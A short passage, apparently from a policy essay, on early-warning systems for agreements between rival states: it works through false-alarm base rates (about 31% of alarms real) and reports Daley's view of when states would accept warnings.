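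A warning system must also avoid setting off the race it is meant to prevent. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a violation each year, inspectors detect 90 percent of violations, and they raise a false alarm in 2 percent of the years without one. Only 31 percent of alarms would be real, so if the other side resumed prohibited work after every alarm, most of its responses would be mistakes. The parties would need a quick way to investigate an alarm together before either acted on it.

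The argument for early warning is weakest when a state has the most to gain from cheating. Daley expects a warning agreement to be attractive when neither side thinks a small lead will become permanent, and when avoiding an emergency effort to catch up is worth more than secrecy. If a large lead would be decisive, a state that expects to fall behind may welcome warnings, but the leading state has little reason to provide them.
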